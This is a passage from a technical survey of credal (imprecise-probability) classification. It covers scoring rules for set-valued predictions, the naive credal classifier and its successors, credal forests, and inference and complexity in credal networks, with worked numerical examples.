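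$$u_{65}(x) = -0.6x^2 + 1.6x, \qquad u_{80}(x) = -1.2x^2 + 2.2x.$$

Both $u_{65}$ and $u_{80}$ score a correct single-class prediction as 1 and a wrong prediction as 0. A two-class prediction that contains the true class scores 0.65 under $u_{65}$ and 0.80 under $u_{80}$, and a three-class prediction that contains it scores 0.47 and 0.60, respectively. The F1 score from information retrieval gives a correct two-class prediction 0.67.

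Risk aversion justifies these scores only for someone who cares about a small number of predictions. Zaffalon and colleagues contrast a patient, who cares about one diagnosis, with an online trader, who cares about the total at the end of the day. Gains and losses average out over many trades. With a logarithmic utility, always listing every class has an advantage over guessing, but that advantage tends to zero as the number of predictions grows. An engineer who evaluates a classifier on thousands of images needs another reason to value a two-class answer, such as being able to send the images that get one to a person.

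### A comparison that depends on the score

In *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?*, Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten (2026) consider a precise classifier that is right in 80% of cases. A more cautious version names only the correct class in 65% of cases, names two classes including the correct one in 20%, and is wrong in the remaining 15%.

| Score | Value of a correct two-class answer | Precise classifier | Cautious classifier |
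|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted accuracy | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| $u_{65}$ | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| $u_{80}$ | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The precise classifier does better than the cautious one under the first two scores and worse under the third. If the two differ only in the 20 cases per hundred where the cautious one gave two classes and one of them was correct, the precise one was right in 15 of those 20, or 75%. The cautious classifier is therefore better exactly when a correct two-class answer earns more than 75% of the credit for a correct single-class answer.

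Zaffalon and colleagues trained a naive Bayes classifier and its credal counterpart on between 5 and 150 real chess endgames with two possible outcomes. Where the credal classifier named both outcomes, naive Bayes was right in 59% to 65% of cases, depending on the number of training examples. The credal classifier did slightly better overall when naming both outcomes scored 0.65, but naive Bayes did slightly better when it scored 0.60. With five training examples, the credal classifier named a single outcome in only 2% of cases and still scored about 0.65, which any classifier can match under the first scoring rule by always naming both outcomes, without looking at the data.

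Since the result can depend on a number that researchers have chosen by convention, Lopes de Souza and colleagues propose asking the user. They use the family $u_\theta(x) = \theta x + (1 - \theta)x^2$. Discounted accuracy corresponds to $\theta = 1$, $u_{65}$ to 1.6 and $u_{80}$ to 2.2. At $\theta = 3$, a correct two-class answer scores as much as a correct single-class answer. The two classifiers in the table tie at $\theta = 2$, so the user's preference between them shows which half of the range from 1 to 3 contains their $\theta$. Four more well-chosen comparisons narrow the range to a width of about 0.06.

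Whatever the value of $\theta$, the scores ignore some differences that may matter to a user. All correct sets of the same size get the same score, although "car or truck" may be more useful than "car or cat" when the object is a car. All wrong answers get 0, although one that names three classes at least shows the user that the prediction was uncertain. *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) extends the scores to problems where some errors are less serious than others. In the paper's example, a drone that misidentifies a plant disease may still call the right expert.

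These scores depend only on the predicted classes, not on the credal set that produced them. Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions*, propose a measure for comparing credal, Bayesian and ensemble predictions, again with an adjustable trade-off between accuracy and precision. Scoring the credal set itself is harder, partly because a theorem limits how far any score can reward honest imprecise forecasts.

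### Set-valued predictions from a single distribution

A precise model can also be used to maximize a score that rewards two-class answers. Given one distribution and the score, it returns the set of classes with the highest expected score. *Efficient Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification* (2019) gives a general method for finding this set. The expected score of a set is its total probability multiplied by the value of a correct answer of that size. The best set of each size therefore contains the most probable classes, so the program sorts the classes by probability and compares one candidate set per size. Tran and colleagues note that the answer always includes the most probable class, so it contains the truth at least as often as a single-class prediction would.

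The average of the three networks' predictions is (0.527, 0.307, 0.167). Under $u_{65}$, the expected score is 0.527 for naming A, 0.65 × 0.833 = 0.542 for naming A and B, and 0.467 for naming all three. An ordinary deep ensemble would therefore answer "A or B", the same answer that the interval credal set gives under maximality. Under discounted accuracy, the ensemble would name A alone.

A high $u_{65}$ is weak evidence that a model represents epistemic uncertainty well, because the score can reward predicting several classes even when their probabilities are known. The credal rules hedge only when the probabilities are uncertain. For the coin with 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, a precise model that maximises $u_{65}$ predicts "heads or tails", with an expected score of 0.65, while a credal classifier predicts "heads", with an expected score of 0.60. More tosses will not change this if the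 frequency stays at 60%, so a credal classifier can score lower than a precise model even when both use the true distribution.

A user can combine the two kinds of caution by treating sets of classes as the options and applying Gamma-maximin to their expected $u_{65}$. With either credal set in the running example, the lowest expected score is 0.38 for A, 0.455 for "A or B" and 0.467 for all three classes. The combined rule therefore selects all three classes, which is more cautious than most users would want when all three networks rank A first.

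Hedging with a single distribution gains little when the classifier is already accurate. Nguyen describes a CIFAR-10 experiment in which a Bayesian neural network averaged 100 sampled predictions and then maximised $u_{65}$. About 32% of the network's wrong answers became sets that contained the true class, but 5% of its correct answers became sets with unnecessary extra classes. Correct answers were nine times as common, so the two effects nearly cancelled, and the score rose only from 90.0% for single classes to 90.5%.

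Nguyen, Zhang and Destercke (2025), in *Credal Ensembling in Multi-Class Classification*, set credal rules against this kind of precise hedging. They used random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees, with 100 trees each. For every input they found a central distribution with the smallest total distance to the trees' outputs, kept the trees closest to it and took the hull of those. Cross-validation, which tests settings on held-out parts of the training data, determined how many trees to keep. E-admissibility then selected the classes. The $u_{65}$ scores in Nguyen's slides, in per cent, include the following:

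| Dataset (number of classes) | Precise forest, maximising $u_{65}$ | Credal, squared distance | Credal, KL divergence | Hull of all trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecoli (8) | 85.5 | 86.1 | 87.1 | 43.6 |
| Dermatology (6) | 97.2 | 97.1 | 98.6 | 51.7 |
| Libras (15) | 76.6 | 73.4 | 79.4 | 14.6 |
| Vowel (11) | 86.6 | 86.4 | 92.4 | 17.8 |
| Wine quality (6) | 68.7 | 68.3 | 68.6 | 36.5 |
| Segment (7) | 97.2 | 97.1 | 97.6 | 71.0 |

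The best credal version measured distance with the KL divergence, which heavily penalises a distribution for giving a low probability to an outcome that is likely under another. It beat the precise forest on five of the six datasets and practically tied on the sixth. The version with squared distance, whose central distribution is the ordinary average, beat the precise forest only on Ecoli. An older credal forest lost to the precise one on all six. The credal versions use the same decision rule but choose their centre differently, so much of the gain may come from a better central distribution. Testing this would require computing precise hedged predictions from the KL-based centre as well.

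The result in the last column is clearer. A hull around all 100 trees includes every outlier, so E-admissibility kept more classes and the score fell. The fall was smallest on Segment, where the full hull scored 71.0%. On Libras it scored 14.6%, not far above the 10.4% for predicting all 15 classes every time. Discarding the outlying trees affected the score far more than the choice between credal and precise methods did.

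## The naive credal classifier and its successors

The oldest credal method for tabular data, such as medical records, is the one in Marco Zaffalon's *The naive credal classifier* (2002). It applies the imprecise Dirichlet model (IDM) to the counts in a naive Bayes classifier and chooses classes by maximality.

### From naive Bayes to a set of priors

Naive Bayes predicts the class $c$ of an object from discrete features with values $a_1, \dots, a_k$. It assumes that the features are independent of each other once the class is known, so that

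$$P(c \mid a_1, \dots, a_k) \propto P(c) \prod_{j=1}^{k} P(a_j \mid c).$$

Training consists of counting. Of $N$ training examples, $n(c)$ belong to class $c$, and $n(a_j, c)$ of those also have the value $a_j$. A Dirichlet prior adds $s$ imaginary examples, of which $s\,t(c)$ belong to class $c$ and $s\,t(a_j, c)$ also have the value $a_j$:

$$P(c) = \frac{n(c) + s\,t(c)}{N + s}, \qquad P(a_j \mid c) = \frac{n(a_j, c) + s\,t(a_j, c)}{n(c) + s\,t(c)}.$$

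The naive credal classifier fixes $s$ and uses every way of dividing the imaginary examples. The probability of each class then has the usual IDM interval, from $n(c)/(N+s)$ to $(n(c)+s)/(N+s)$, and the probability of each feature value within a class has a similar interval.

Multiplying the endpoints of these intervals would overstate the uncertainty, because an imaginary example assigned to one class cannot also be assigned to another. The classifier therefore compares two classes under the same prior. Class $c'$ beats class $c''$ only if $P(c' \mid a)/P(c'' \mid a)$ exceeds 1 under every prior in the set, and the classifier returns all the classes that no other class beats.

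The worst prior for $c'$ gives it no imaginary examples with the observed feature values, and gives $c''$ as many as its share allows. That leaves one number to choose, the weight $x = s\,t(c'')$, and the smallest ratio is

$$\inf_{0 < x < s} \left[\frac{n(c'') + x}{n(c') + s - x}\right]^{k-1} \prod_{j=1}^{k} \frac{n(a_j, c')}{n(a_j, c'') + x}.$$

This function of $x$ is convex unless one of the counts for $c'$ is zero, so a computer can find its minimum quickly.

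With a single feature, the first factor disappears and the smallest ratio is $n(a, c')/(n(a, c'') + s)$. Suppose $s = 1$ and, of the training examples with the observed value, three belong to $c'$ and one to $c''$. The ratio is 3/2, so the classifier returns only $c'$. With counts of 2 and 1, the ratio is 1, so the worst prior produces a tie and the classifier returns both classes. In general, the classifier returns a single class only if that class leads by more than $s$ examples. With $s = 2$, it would return both classes for counts of 3 and 1 as well.

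### Cases that the prior decides

A case is prior-dependent if the most probable class changes with the choice of prior. With two classes, this happens when the probability interval for either class includes 1/2. In the one-feature example, the interval for $c'$ is [0.6, 0.8] with counts of 3 and 1, and [0.5, 0.75] with counts of 2 and 1.

Naive Bayes also classifies prior-dependent cases, but its output does not mark them. Suppose that ten training examples belong to one class and four to another, and that two examples from each class share the observed value of a yes-or-no feature. The data then favour neither class for a new example with that value. Naive Bayes with Laplace's rule applied to each table of counts gives the larger class a probability of 0.524 and predicts it, while the naive credal classifier returns both classes.

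Corani and Zaffalon (2008), in *Learning Reliable Classifiers From Small or Incomplete Data Sets*, tested how naive Bayes performs on such cases. They took 18 public datasets, used half of each for training and half for testing, and deleted 5% of the feature values at random. They repeated the deletion 100 times and set $s = 1$. The credal classifier in this experiment ignored the missing values, as naive Bayes does, so only the prior could make it undecided. The results for five of the datasets and the overall average were as follows:

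| Dataset (number of classes) | Single-class answers | Naive Bayes accuracy on these | Naive Bayes accuracy on the rest | Sets of several classes that contain the true one | Average size of these sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass (6) | 52.1% | 80.4% | 53.6% | 79.5% | 2.4 |
| Letter (26) | 91.6% | 77.0% | 22.0% | 57.7% | 2.7 |
| Pendigits (10) | 96.3% | 89.5% | 26.7% | 81.8% | 2.5 |
| Segment (7) | 89.3% | 95.6% | 52.5% | 96.7% | 3.7 |
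| Spambase (2) | 99.5% | 89.4% | 31% | 100% | 2.0 |
| Average of all 18 | 91.1% | 83.2% | 48.4% | 84.0% | 2.6 |

The last two averages cover only the datasets with more than two classes. In every dataset, naive Bayes was less accurate on the undecided cases than on the others. When the credal classifier gave a single class, naive Bayes almost always chose the same one, so in practice the two differ only on the undecided cases. Glass had the most undecided cases because it has six classes and only about 100 training examples. The Spambase figure of 31% comes from 0.5% of the test cases and varied a lot between runs.

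More training data makes prior-dependent cases rarer but does not eliminate them, because some combinations of features stay rare. De Campos and colleagues describe an experiment with 4,500 images of 24 kinds of surface, such as textiles, carpets and woods. Only 5% of the images were prior-dependent. Naive Bayes was right on 56% of those and 94% of the others. For the prior-dependent images, the credal classifier returned 2.4 classes on average, and its sets contained the true class 85% of the time.

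The classes in an undecided answer are not necessarily equally likely to be right. On Segment, naive Bayes was right on 52.5% of the undecided cases, more often than a random choice from the returned sets would be. Maximality keeps a class if even one extreme prior prevents the others from beating it, and on this dataset it discards a useful ranking of the classes.

### Would a probability threshold do as well?

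A much simpler way to be cautious is to run naive Bayes and abstain whenever its highest probability falls below a threshold. Corani and Zaffalon acknowledge that, with two classes, a threshold would do the same job if every probability interval had the same width. The naive credal classifier can do more than a threshold only because its intervals vary in width, depending on how much information the training data contain about the particular case.

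To see how much the credal classifier adds, they compared cases where it was decided with cases where it was undecided but naive Bayes gave similar probabilities. Across the 18 datasets, naive Bayes gave its chosen class a probability above 90% in 62% of cases. The credal classifier was undecided on 1.5% of these confident cases. Naive Bayes was right on 54% of the undecided ones, compared with 94% of the rest. Accepting every prediction with a naive Bayes probability above 90% would have included all of these undecided cases. In the surface experiment, half of the prior-dependent images also had a naive Bayes probability above 90%.

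The credal classifier can also be decisive when naive Bayes is unsure. On Spambase, it gave a single class in about 40% of the cases where the naive Bayes probability was between 50% and 55%. A small lead can be well established, as with the coin that landed heads in 600 of 1,000 tosses. On Spect, a medical dataset with only 67 training examples, the credal classifier was undecided whenever the naive Bayes probability was below 75%, and naive Bayes did no better than random guessing on those cases.

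Part of the problem with the threshold is specific to naive Bayes. As Antonucci, Cattaneo and Corani (2011) explain in *Likelihood-based naive credal classifier*, naive Bayes treats every feature as independent evidence and therefore tends to assign too high a probability to the class it predicts. If a symptom is three times as common in one disease as in another, and the two diseases are otherwise equally likely, a patient with the symptom has the first disease with probability 0.75. If the table records the same symptom in four columns, naive Bayes raises the 3-to-1 ratio to the fourth power, which gives odds of 81 to 1, or a probability of 0.988. The credal classifier can't detect this error because it makes the same independence assumption under every prior.

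The experiments therefore show that prior-dependence can identify errors that are not apparent from naive Bayes probabilities, but not that a credal classifier outperforms a well-calibrated model that abstains below a probability threshold. Testing that would require comparing the two at equal abstention rates, whereas Corani and Zaffalon compared cases within bands of naive Bayes probability. Cases where naive Bayes was confident but the credal classifier was undecided were also rare, at about 0.9% of the total.

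### When one count is zero

A single zero among the counts for $c'$ makes the smallest ratio zero. Suppose two classes have ten training examples each and an object has three features, each with two possible values. The object's first two values each occur nine times in $c'$ and once in $c''$, while the third never occurs in $c'$ and occurs once in $c''$. Naive Bayes with Laplace's rule favours $c'$ by 12.5 to 1. The credal classifier returns both classes, and would still do so if another hundred features favoured $c'$.

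A class with no training examples causes a different problem. Some priors give it a share of the imaginary examples and let all of these match the object, so every feature has probability 1 under that class. If a rival class has 100 examples, and half of them match the object on each of ten features, then with $s = 1$ the smallest ratio of the rival's probability to the empty class's is $100 \times 0.5^{10}$, or about 0.098. This is below 1, so the classifier keeps the empty class.

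In both situations the classifier can be undecided about cases that are easy for naive Bayes. *Restricting the IDM for classification* (Corani and Benavoli, 2010) addresses this by excluding the most extreme priors. It uses the remedy mentioned earlier for zero lower probabilities, moving each prior towards the uniform one by an amount set by a parameter $\varepsilon$, where 0 gives the original credal classifier and 1 gives naive Bayes. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the three features in the example above still leave the case undecided, because the worst prior makes the unseen value extremely improbable under $c'$. But the ratio is no longer zero, and $c'$ wins if the number of features favouring it by nine to one rises from two to five.

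De Campos and colleagues report that, on a dataset about stored squash with many zero counts, this repair with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ raised the share of single-class answers from 32% to 42%. The accuracy of naive Bayes rose from 70% to 80% on the cases where the credal classifier gave a single class and fell from 64% to 56% on the rest, so the repaired classifier was better at separating easy cases from hard ones. On two other datasets, where the problem was classes with few or no examples, a larger $\varepsilon$ produced more single-class answers but made them less accurate. The right value depends on how the user weighs getting more single-class answers against their accuracy.

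### Data that are missing for a reason

Most classifiers skip missing values. This is harmless if the data are missing at random, meaning that the chance of a value being missing does not depend on the value itself. Gaps left by a broken sensor are of this kind. A poll violates the condition if one party's supporters refuse to answer. De Campos and colleagues give the example of six voters, three on the left and three on the right, in which two of the voters on the right decline to answer. Ignoring the gaps puts the right's share at 1/4. Filling them in every possible way gives an interval from 1/6 to 1/2, which contains the true share. It is impossible to tell from the incomplete data alone whether the values are missing at random.

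Corani and Zaffalon built this idea into a second version of the classifier, NCC2. The user declares which features have values missing at random, and NCC2 ignores those gaps. For the other features, a class $c'$ beats another class $c''$ only if its ratio exceeds 1 under every prior and every way of completing the data. The worst completion of the training data is easy to find without listing them all. In that completion, missing values in examples of $c'$ differ from the value observed in the example being classified, and missing values in examples of $c''$ match it.

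In the one-feature case, counts of 3 and 1 gave a ratio of 3/2. If one further example of $c''$ has no recorded value, the worst completion raises the count for $c''$ to 2, the ratio falls to 3/(2 + 1) = 1, and the case becomes undecided. The object to be classified may also have missing values, and NCC2 must then account for every value they could take. A shortcut keeps the running time roughly quadratic in the number of features.

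This protection can greatly reduce the number of single-class answers. When Corani and Zaffalon made NCC2 treat the randomly deleted 5% of values as suspicious, the share of single-class answers fell from 91% to 33%. On Splice, a dataset with three classes and many features, NCC2 never narrowed its answer to a single class, although naive Bayes was right about 95% of the time. Each extra feature adds missing values, and the worst completion fills them all in with values that count against the same class.

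NCC2's caution helped when the missing values were misleading. In a dataset of US congressional votes, Corani and Zaffalon reduced the features to three votes, then erased two of them for certain members of one party in the training data and certain members of the other party in the test data. Cross-validation on the training data put naive Bayes's accuracy at 88.2%, but it was 71.4% on the test data. NCC2 gave a single answer in 55.3% of test cases and was right in 99.2% of those. On the rest, naive Bayes was right 37.1% of the time, worse than chance. The pattern was designed to mislead, and a real dataset would rarely change so neatly between training and use. The experiment still shows that held-out data cannot reveal an error if the same process produced their missing values.

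Knowledge about the missing values lets NCC2 recover many of the single-class answers it would otherwise lose. On a waveform dataset with many values deleted, declaring that values in half of the features were missing at random raised the share of single-class answers from 10% to 58.5%. In a eucalyptus dataset, 35 cases lacked a value for "vigour", and every class had at least one vigour level with a count of zero. For each class, some way of filling in the missing value therefore gave a zero count, so NCC2 returned all five classes. When Corani and Zaffalon specified that vigour lay in the lowest five of its seven levels, NCC2 classified 32 of the 35 cases correctly with a single class.

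### Relaxing the independence assumption

Later credal classifiers change either the independence assumption or the place where the set of priors enters. The lazy version that de Campos and colleagues describe trains a new naive credal classifier for each object, using only the 25 most similar training examples. If the classifier returns more than one class, it adds 20 more examples and tries again. Features tend to depend on each other less within a small neighbourhood. Under discounted accuracy, this version beat the original on 19 of 36 datasets, tied on 11 and lost on 6. Some of the gain must come from the stopping rule, because it adds data until a single class remains, and discounted accuracy favours single-class answers. But the lazy version was also more accurate on large datasets, where both versions nearly always returned a single class.

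A more direct approach lets each feature depend on one other feature as well as on the class. This usually improves naive Bayes, but the credal version often did worse than the naive credal classifier. Dividing the same examples among more combinations of values leaves many combinations with no examples, and these zero counts make a credal classifier return several classes instead of one.

AODE (averaged one-dependence estimators) avoids choosing which features depend on which. It trains one model per feature, in which all the other features depend on that feature and on the class, and averages the models' predictions with equal weights. *Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients* (Corani and Antonucci, 2012) replaces the equal weights with weights learned from data and uses a set of priors over the models. The set contains every prior that gives each model a probability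 of at least 0.01. The probabilities within each model are still estimated with a single prior. A case is now prior-dependent if its predicted class changes with the choice of prior over the models.

Bayesian weights turned out to be a poor basis for this because they concentrate on one model. If two models have log-likelihoods of −100 and −110, the ratio of their Bayesian weights is about 22,000 to 1. Corani and Antonucci drop any model whose likelihood is less than a ten-thousandth of the best, so only the first model remains and varying the prior has no effect. They instead propose weighting each model by its proportional improvement in log-likelihood over a model that ignores all the features. If that model has a log-likelihood of −200, the weights are 1 − 100/200 = 0.50 and 1 − 110/200 = 0.45, leaving aside small terms for the prior, so both models contribute. With these weights, the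 precise ensemble was slightly but consistently better than AODE, and the credal ensemble compared favourably with the Bayesian-weighted version and with earlier credal classifiers.

### Trees and forests

A decision tree sorts each example by one feature after another until the example reaches a leaf, then predicts its class from the class counts there. The usual way to grow a tree is to split on the feature that most reduces the entropy of the classes, a measure of how mixed they are. In 2003, Abellán and Moral changed this criterion to compute IDM intervals for the class probabilities in each branch and use the entropy of the most even distribution that the intervals allow.

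Suppose five of ten patients are ill. A blood test separates the ill from the healthy perfectly, and so does the patient number, since each patient has a different one. Splitting on either feature reduces ordinary entropy from 1 bit to 0. Under the IDM with $s = 1$, a branch with five patients of the same class allows probabilities as even as 5/6 and 1/6, with an entropy of 0.65 bits. A branch with a single patient allows 1/2 and 1/2, with an entropy of 1 bit. The credal criterion therefore ranks the blood test higher and assigns no gain to the patient number.

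De Campos and colleagues call such a tree semi-imprecise because it uses intervals while growing but can still predict a single class. A fully credal tree also applies the IDM to the counts at each leaf. The condition is then the same as for one feature, so with $s = 1$, a leaf with counts of 3 and 1 gives one class, and a leaf with counts of 2 and 1 gives two.

A credal forest's prediction can depend on how it combines its trees. Zhang, Quost and Masson (2025), in *Cautious classifier ensembles for set-valued decision-making*, combine the probability intervals of the ensemble's members, whereas the forests in the previous section used a hull around the trees' single predictions. For example, suppose three trees have leaves with class counts (3, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2). With $s = 1$, their intervals for the first class are [0.6, 0.8], [0.5, 0.75] and [0.25, 0.5]. Averaging the lower and upper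 bounds gives [0.45, 0.68], which leaves the forest undecided. If the trees vote instead, the forest predicts the first class, because only the first tree selects a single class.

Averaged intervals reflect how few examples the leaves contain, but they can hide disagreement between trees. If two trees give intervals of [0.8, 0.9] and [0.1, 0.2], the average is [0.45, 0.55], which is as narrow as either. A hull reflects the disagreement but not the size of the leaves.

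### Several labels, and profiles instead of features

A multi-label version of the naive credal classifier handles objects that can have several labels at once. It makes one label the parent of all the others and gives each label its own copy of the features. The copies keep the dependency graph a tree, which makes the dominance test practical to compute. Carranza Alarcón and Destercke describe the underlying logic as skeptical because it accepts a conclusion only if the conclusion holds under every model in the set. A photograph might therefore get a definite yes for "beach", a definite no for "snow" and no verdict on "sunset".

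*Credal discrete classifier* (Chen, Gilet and colleagues, 2025) builds on a different precise model, the discrete Bayesian classifier, which divides the input space into regions called profiles and estimates the probability of each profile within each class. A profile works like a single feature with many values, so the classifier needs no independence assumption. Choosing the profiles becomes the difficult part, because finer profiles contain fewer examples. The credal version represents uncertainty about the estimated probabilities with belief functions, which assign probability to sets of outcomes. Each possible decision then has an interval of expected losses, and the classifier returns several classes when the intervals do not identify a single best one. Chen and colleagues designed it to cope better with imperfect data and changes in distribution, and it often matched or outperformed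 precise classifiers on several benchmark datasets.

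## Credal networks

The naive credal classifier allows only one pattern of dependence, in which the class influences every feature and the features do not influence each other. A credal network can use any pattern that fits in a directed graph without cycles. It extends the Bayesian network, a graph in which each node is a variable and each arrow runs from a parent to a child. Every node has a table that gives the variable's distribution for each combination of its parents' values. The graph also encodes an independence assumption, which is that someone who knows the values of a variable's parents learns nothing more about it from any other variable, except its descendants. The probability of a complete set of values is therefore a product with one factor from each table:

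$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i).$$

A credal network replaces each distribution in these tables with a credal set. An expert may be willing to say that a test detects between 80% and 90% of infections but not to give a single figure. *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks* (Mauá, de Campos and colleagues, 2013) cites one argument for these models, that they make it easier to consult experts. The naive credal classifier is a simple credal network whose tables all share one supply of imaginary examples.

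### Bounds for two variables

Let $a$ mean that a patient has an infection and $b$ that a test for it is positive. Suppose that $P(a)$ lies in [0.3, 0.4], $P(b \mid a)$ in [0.8, 0.9] and $P(b \mid \text{not } a)$ in [0.1, 0.2]. The probability of a positive test is

$$P(b) = P(a)\,P(b \mid a) + P(\text{not } a)\,P(b \mid \text{not } a).$$

This rises with each of the three inputs, so the lower probability is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31 and the upper probability is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48.

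After a positive test, the probability of infection is $P(a)P(b \mid a)/P(b)$. It is lowest when the infection rate and the test's sensitivity are at their lower bounds and the false positive rate is at its upper bound, which gives 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63. It is highest at the opposite bounds, which give 0.36/(0.36 + 0.06), or about 0.86. Dividing the bounds of the numerator by the bounds of $P(b)$ would give the much wider interval [0.5, 1], because it lets the same input take different values in the numerator and denominator.

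Three inputs with two endpoints each make eight combinations, and the smallest and largest answers always occur among them. This assumes that the choice of distribution for one row of a table does not restrict the choice for another, which *Inference with Separately Specified Sets of Probabilities in Credal Networks* (da Rocha and Cozman, 2002) calls separate specification. The number of combinations grows quickly. In the paper's example, one variable has three parents, every variable has three values, and every credal set has three corners. The four tables have 30 rows in total, so there are $3^{30}$ combinations, or about 206 trillion.

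### Two meanings of independence

The product formula needs a definition of independence that works for sets of distributions. Under strong independence, two variables are independent under every corner of their joint credal set. The joint credal set of the network, called its strong extension, is then the convex hull of all the Bayesian networks formed by picking a distribution for each row. Averages of these networks usually violate independence, for the reason given in the first section, but they don't affect the bounds.

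Epistemic irrelevance is a weaker condition, under which learning the value of a variable $X$ leaves the credal set for $Y$ unchanged. The condition applies to the set as a whole, so $X$ and $Y$ may still be dependent under individual distributions. *Epistemic irrelevance in credal nets* (2010) explains that the condition is also asymmetric, so $X$ can be irrelevant to $Y$ without $Y$ being irrelevant to $X$.

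Mauá and colleagues give an example that amounts to tossing two coins, each with a probability of heads in [0.4, 0.5]. Under strong independence, the lower probability that the coins match is 1/2. If each coin is only epistemically irrelevant to the other, the lower probability is 5/11. The joint distribution that produces 5/11 assigns probability 2/11 to two heads and 3/11 to each of the other three outcomes. The first coin then lands heads with probability 0.4 if the second lands heads, and 0.5 if the second lands tails. Both values lie within the original interval, so the credal set allows the correlation.

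The choice between strong independence and epistemic irrelevance can change a prediction. In another of their examples, a system is in one of two hidden states at each of two times, and the state at each time produces a reading of 0 or 1. The second reading is 0, and we want the probability that the first was also 0. The lower probability is 4/7 under strong independence and 13/28 under epistemic irrelevance. A credal classifier would therefore predict 0 under strong independence but return both values under epistemic irrelevance. The lower probability is smaller under epistemic irrelevance because the second reading has imprecise probabilities given its hidden state, and epistemic irrelevance lets these also depend on the first reading.

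Strong independence suits a modeller who believes that one Bayesian network with this graph is correct but knows its probability tables only within bounds. Epistemic irrelevance suits a modeller who doubts that the independence holds exactly. De Bock (2017), in *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance*, describes epistemic irrelevance as a relaxed form of independence that tolerates mild correlation. The two concepts give the same bounds for some queries. Mauá and colleagues proved this for queries about the latest hidden state of a system, given the readings up to that point.

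### How hard the bounds are to compute

Exact bounds can be far harder to compute than a probability in a Bayesian network, and the difficulty depends on the graph. A graph is singly connected, or a polytree, if at most one path joins any two nodes, ignoring the direction of the arrows. It is a tree if each node also has at most one parent. In the table, "polynomial" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the network's size. "NP-hard" means that a polynomial algorithm for the problem could be used to solve a large family of other problems in polynomial time, which nobody knows how to do.

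| Graph and query | Strong independence | Epistemic irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of hidden states with readings, latest state | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Tree | NP-hard, even with at most three values per variable | Polynomial |
| Polytree | NP-hard, but polynomial if all variables are binary | NP-hard, even with at most three values per variable |
| General graph | NP^PP-complete | NP^PP-hard |

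Da Rocha and Cozman's proof for polytrees shows where the difficulty comes from. It turns a question such as whether some of the numbers 3, 5 and 9 add up to 12 into a credal network. The network has one variable per number, each with a credal set whose two corners put all the probability on 0 or all of it on the number. Further variables add up the results. Each combination of corners selects a subset, so the upper probability of a total of 12 is 1 if some subset adds up to 12 and 0 if none does. Here 3 and 9 work, but no known method is always fast with hundreds of large numbers. This construction needs variables with many values, but Mauá and colleagues found others that need only three values per variable. Mauá et al. later showed in *Probabilistic Inference in Credal Networks* that the results still hold without zero probabilities, so the difficulty does not depend on deterministic tables.

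A general graph adds a second difficulty, because computing the probability for even one combination of corners means summing over a huge number of cases. The complexity class NP^PP captures this mixture of search and counting. *Propositional and Relational Bayesian Networks Associated with Imprecise and Qualitative Probabilistic Assessments* (Cozman, de Campos and colleagues, 2004) proves that inference under strong independence is complete for this class, meaning that it is one of the hardest problems in the class. The paper points out that the class also contains a familiar problem for ordinary Bayesian networks, finding the most probable values of some variables while summing over the rest. One can convert a credal network into that problem by giving each credal set an extra parent that selects one of its corners.

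Epistemic irrelevance makes inference in trees tractable because the worst-case distribution can differ in each situation, so an algorithm can optimise each node locally. However, De Bock notes that the product formula no longer holds and that researchers must develop algorithms from scratch. A linear program can handle any graph, but its size grows exponentially with the network. A polynomial-time algorithm for all polytrees is unlikely to exist, since it would make every problem in NP solvable in polynomial time.

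These are worst-case results for exact answers. Mauá and colleagues cite a method for strong independence that approximates the answer to within any chosen error in polynomial time if the variables have a bounded number of values and the graph is close enough to a tree.

### Exact bounds with 2U

Fagiuoli and Zaffalon's 2U algorithm (1998) computes exact bounds on polytrees of binary variables under strong independence. It adapts belief propagation, the standard message-passing method for Bayesian networks, by having neighbouring nodes exchange intervals instead of single numbers.

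To see how it works, add a third variable $c$ to the example, which is true if the doctor prescribes an antibiotic. Let $P(c \mid b)$ lie in [0.7, 0.8] and $P(c \mid \text{not } b)$ in [0.1, 0.3]. The message from $b$ to $c$ is the interval already computed for a positive test, [0.31, 0.48]. Combining it with the table for $c$ gives a prescription a lower probability of 0.31 × 0.7 + 0.69 × 0.1 = 0.286 and an upper probability of 0.48 × 0.8 + 0.52 × 0.3 = 0.54.

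Evidence moves against the arrows as a likelihood ratio. Suppose that a pharmacist sees the prescription but not the test result. The message from $c$ to $b$ is the ratio $r = P(c \mid b)/P(c \mid \text{not } b)$, which lies between 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 and 0.8/0.1 = 8. The message from $b$ to $a$ is then

$$\frac{P(b \mid a)\,r + P(\text{not } b \mid a)}{P(b \mid \text{not } a)\,r + P(\text{not } b \mid \text{not } a)},$$

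which lies between 1.63 and 4.29. The odds of infection before any evidence are between 3 to 7 and 2 to 3. Multiplying the two intervals gives odds between 0.70 and 2.86, so the probability of infection given the prescription is between 0.41 and 0.74.

The algorithm needs both binary variables and a polytree. One number describes a distribution over a binary variable, so two endpoints describe a credal set completely. In a polytree, messages that reach a node from different directions depend on different tables, so their worst cases can occur together. For a node with $m$ parents, the work is proportional to $4^m$ in the worst case, which is the square of the number of rows in the node's table.

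When variables have three or more values, the messages are sets with many corners, and combining them multiplies the number of corners. Da Rocha and Cozman reduce this number by discarding points that are averages of others, separately for each row wherever possible. They tested their algorithm on an 18-variable polytree for diagnosing why a car does not start, after giving two of its binary variables a third value. It examined 3,490 of more than a billion candidate points. The algorithm does not guarantee a large reduction in general, because there may be few points to discard.

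### Approximate bounds

An approximation can produce an outer interval, which contains the exact one, or an inner interval, which lies inside it. An outer interval may leave a classifier undecided unnecessarily, while an inner one may lead it to choose a class that the exact bounds would not justify.

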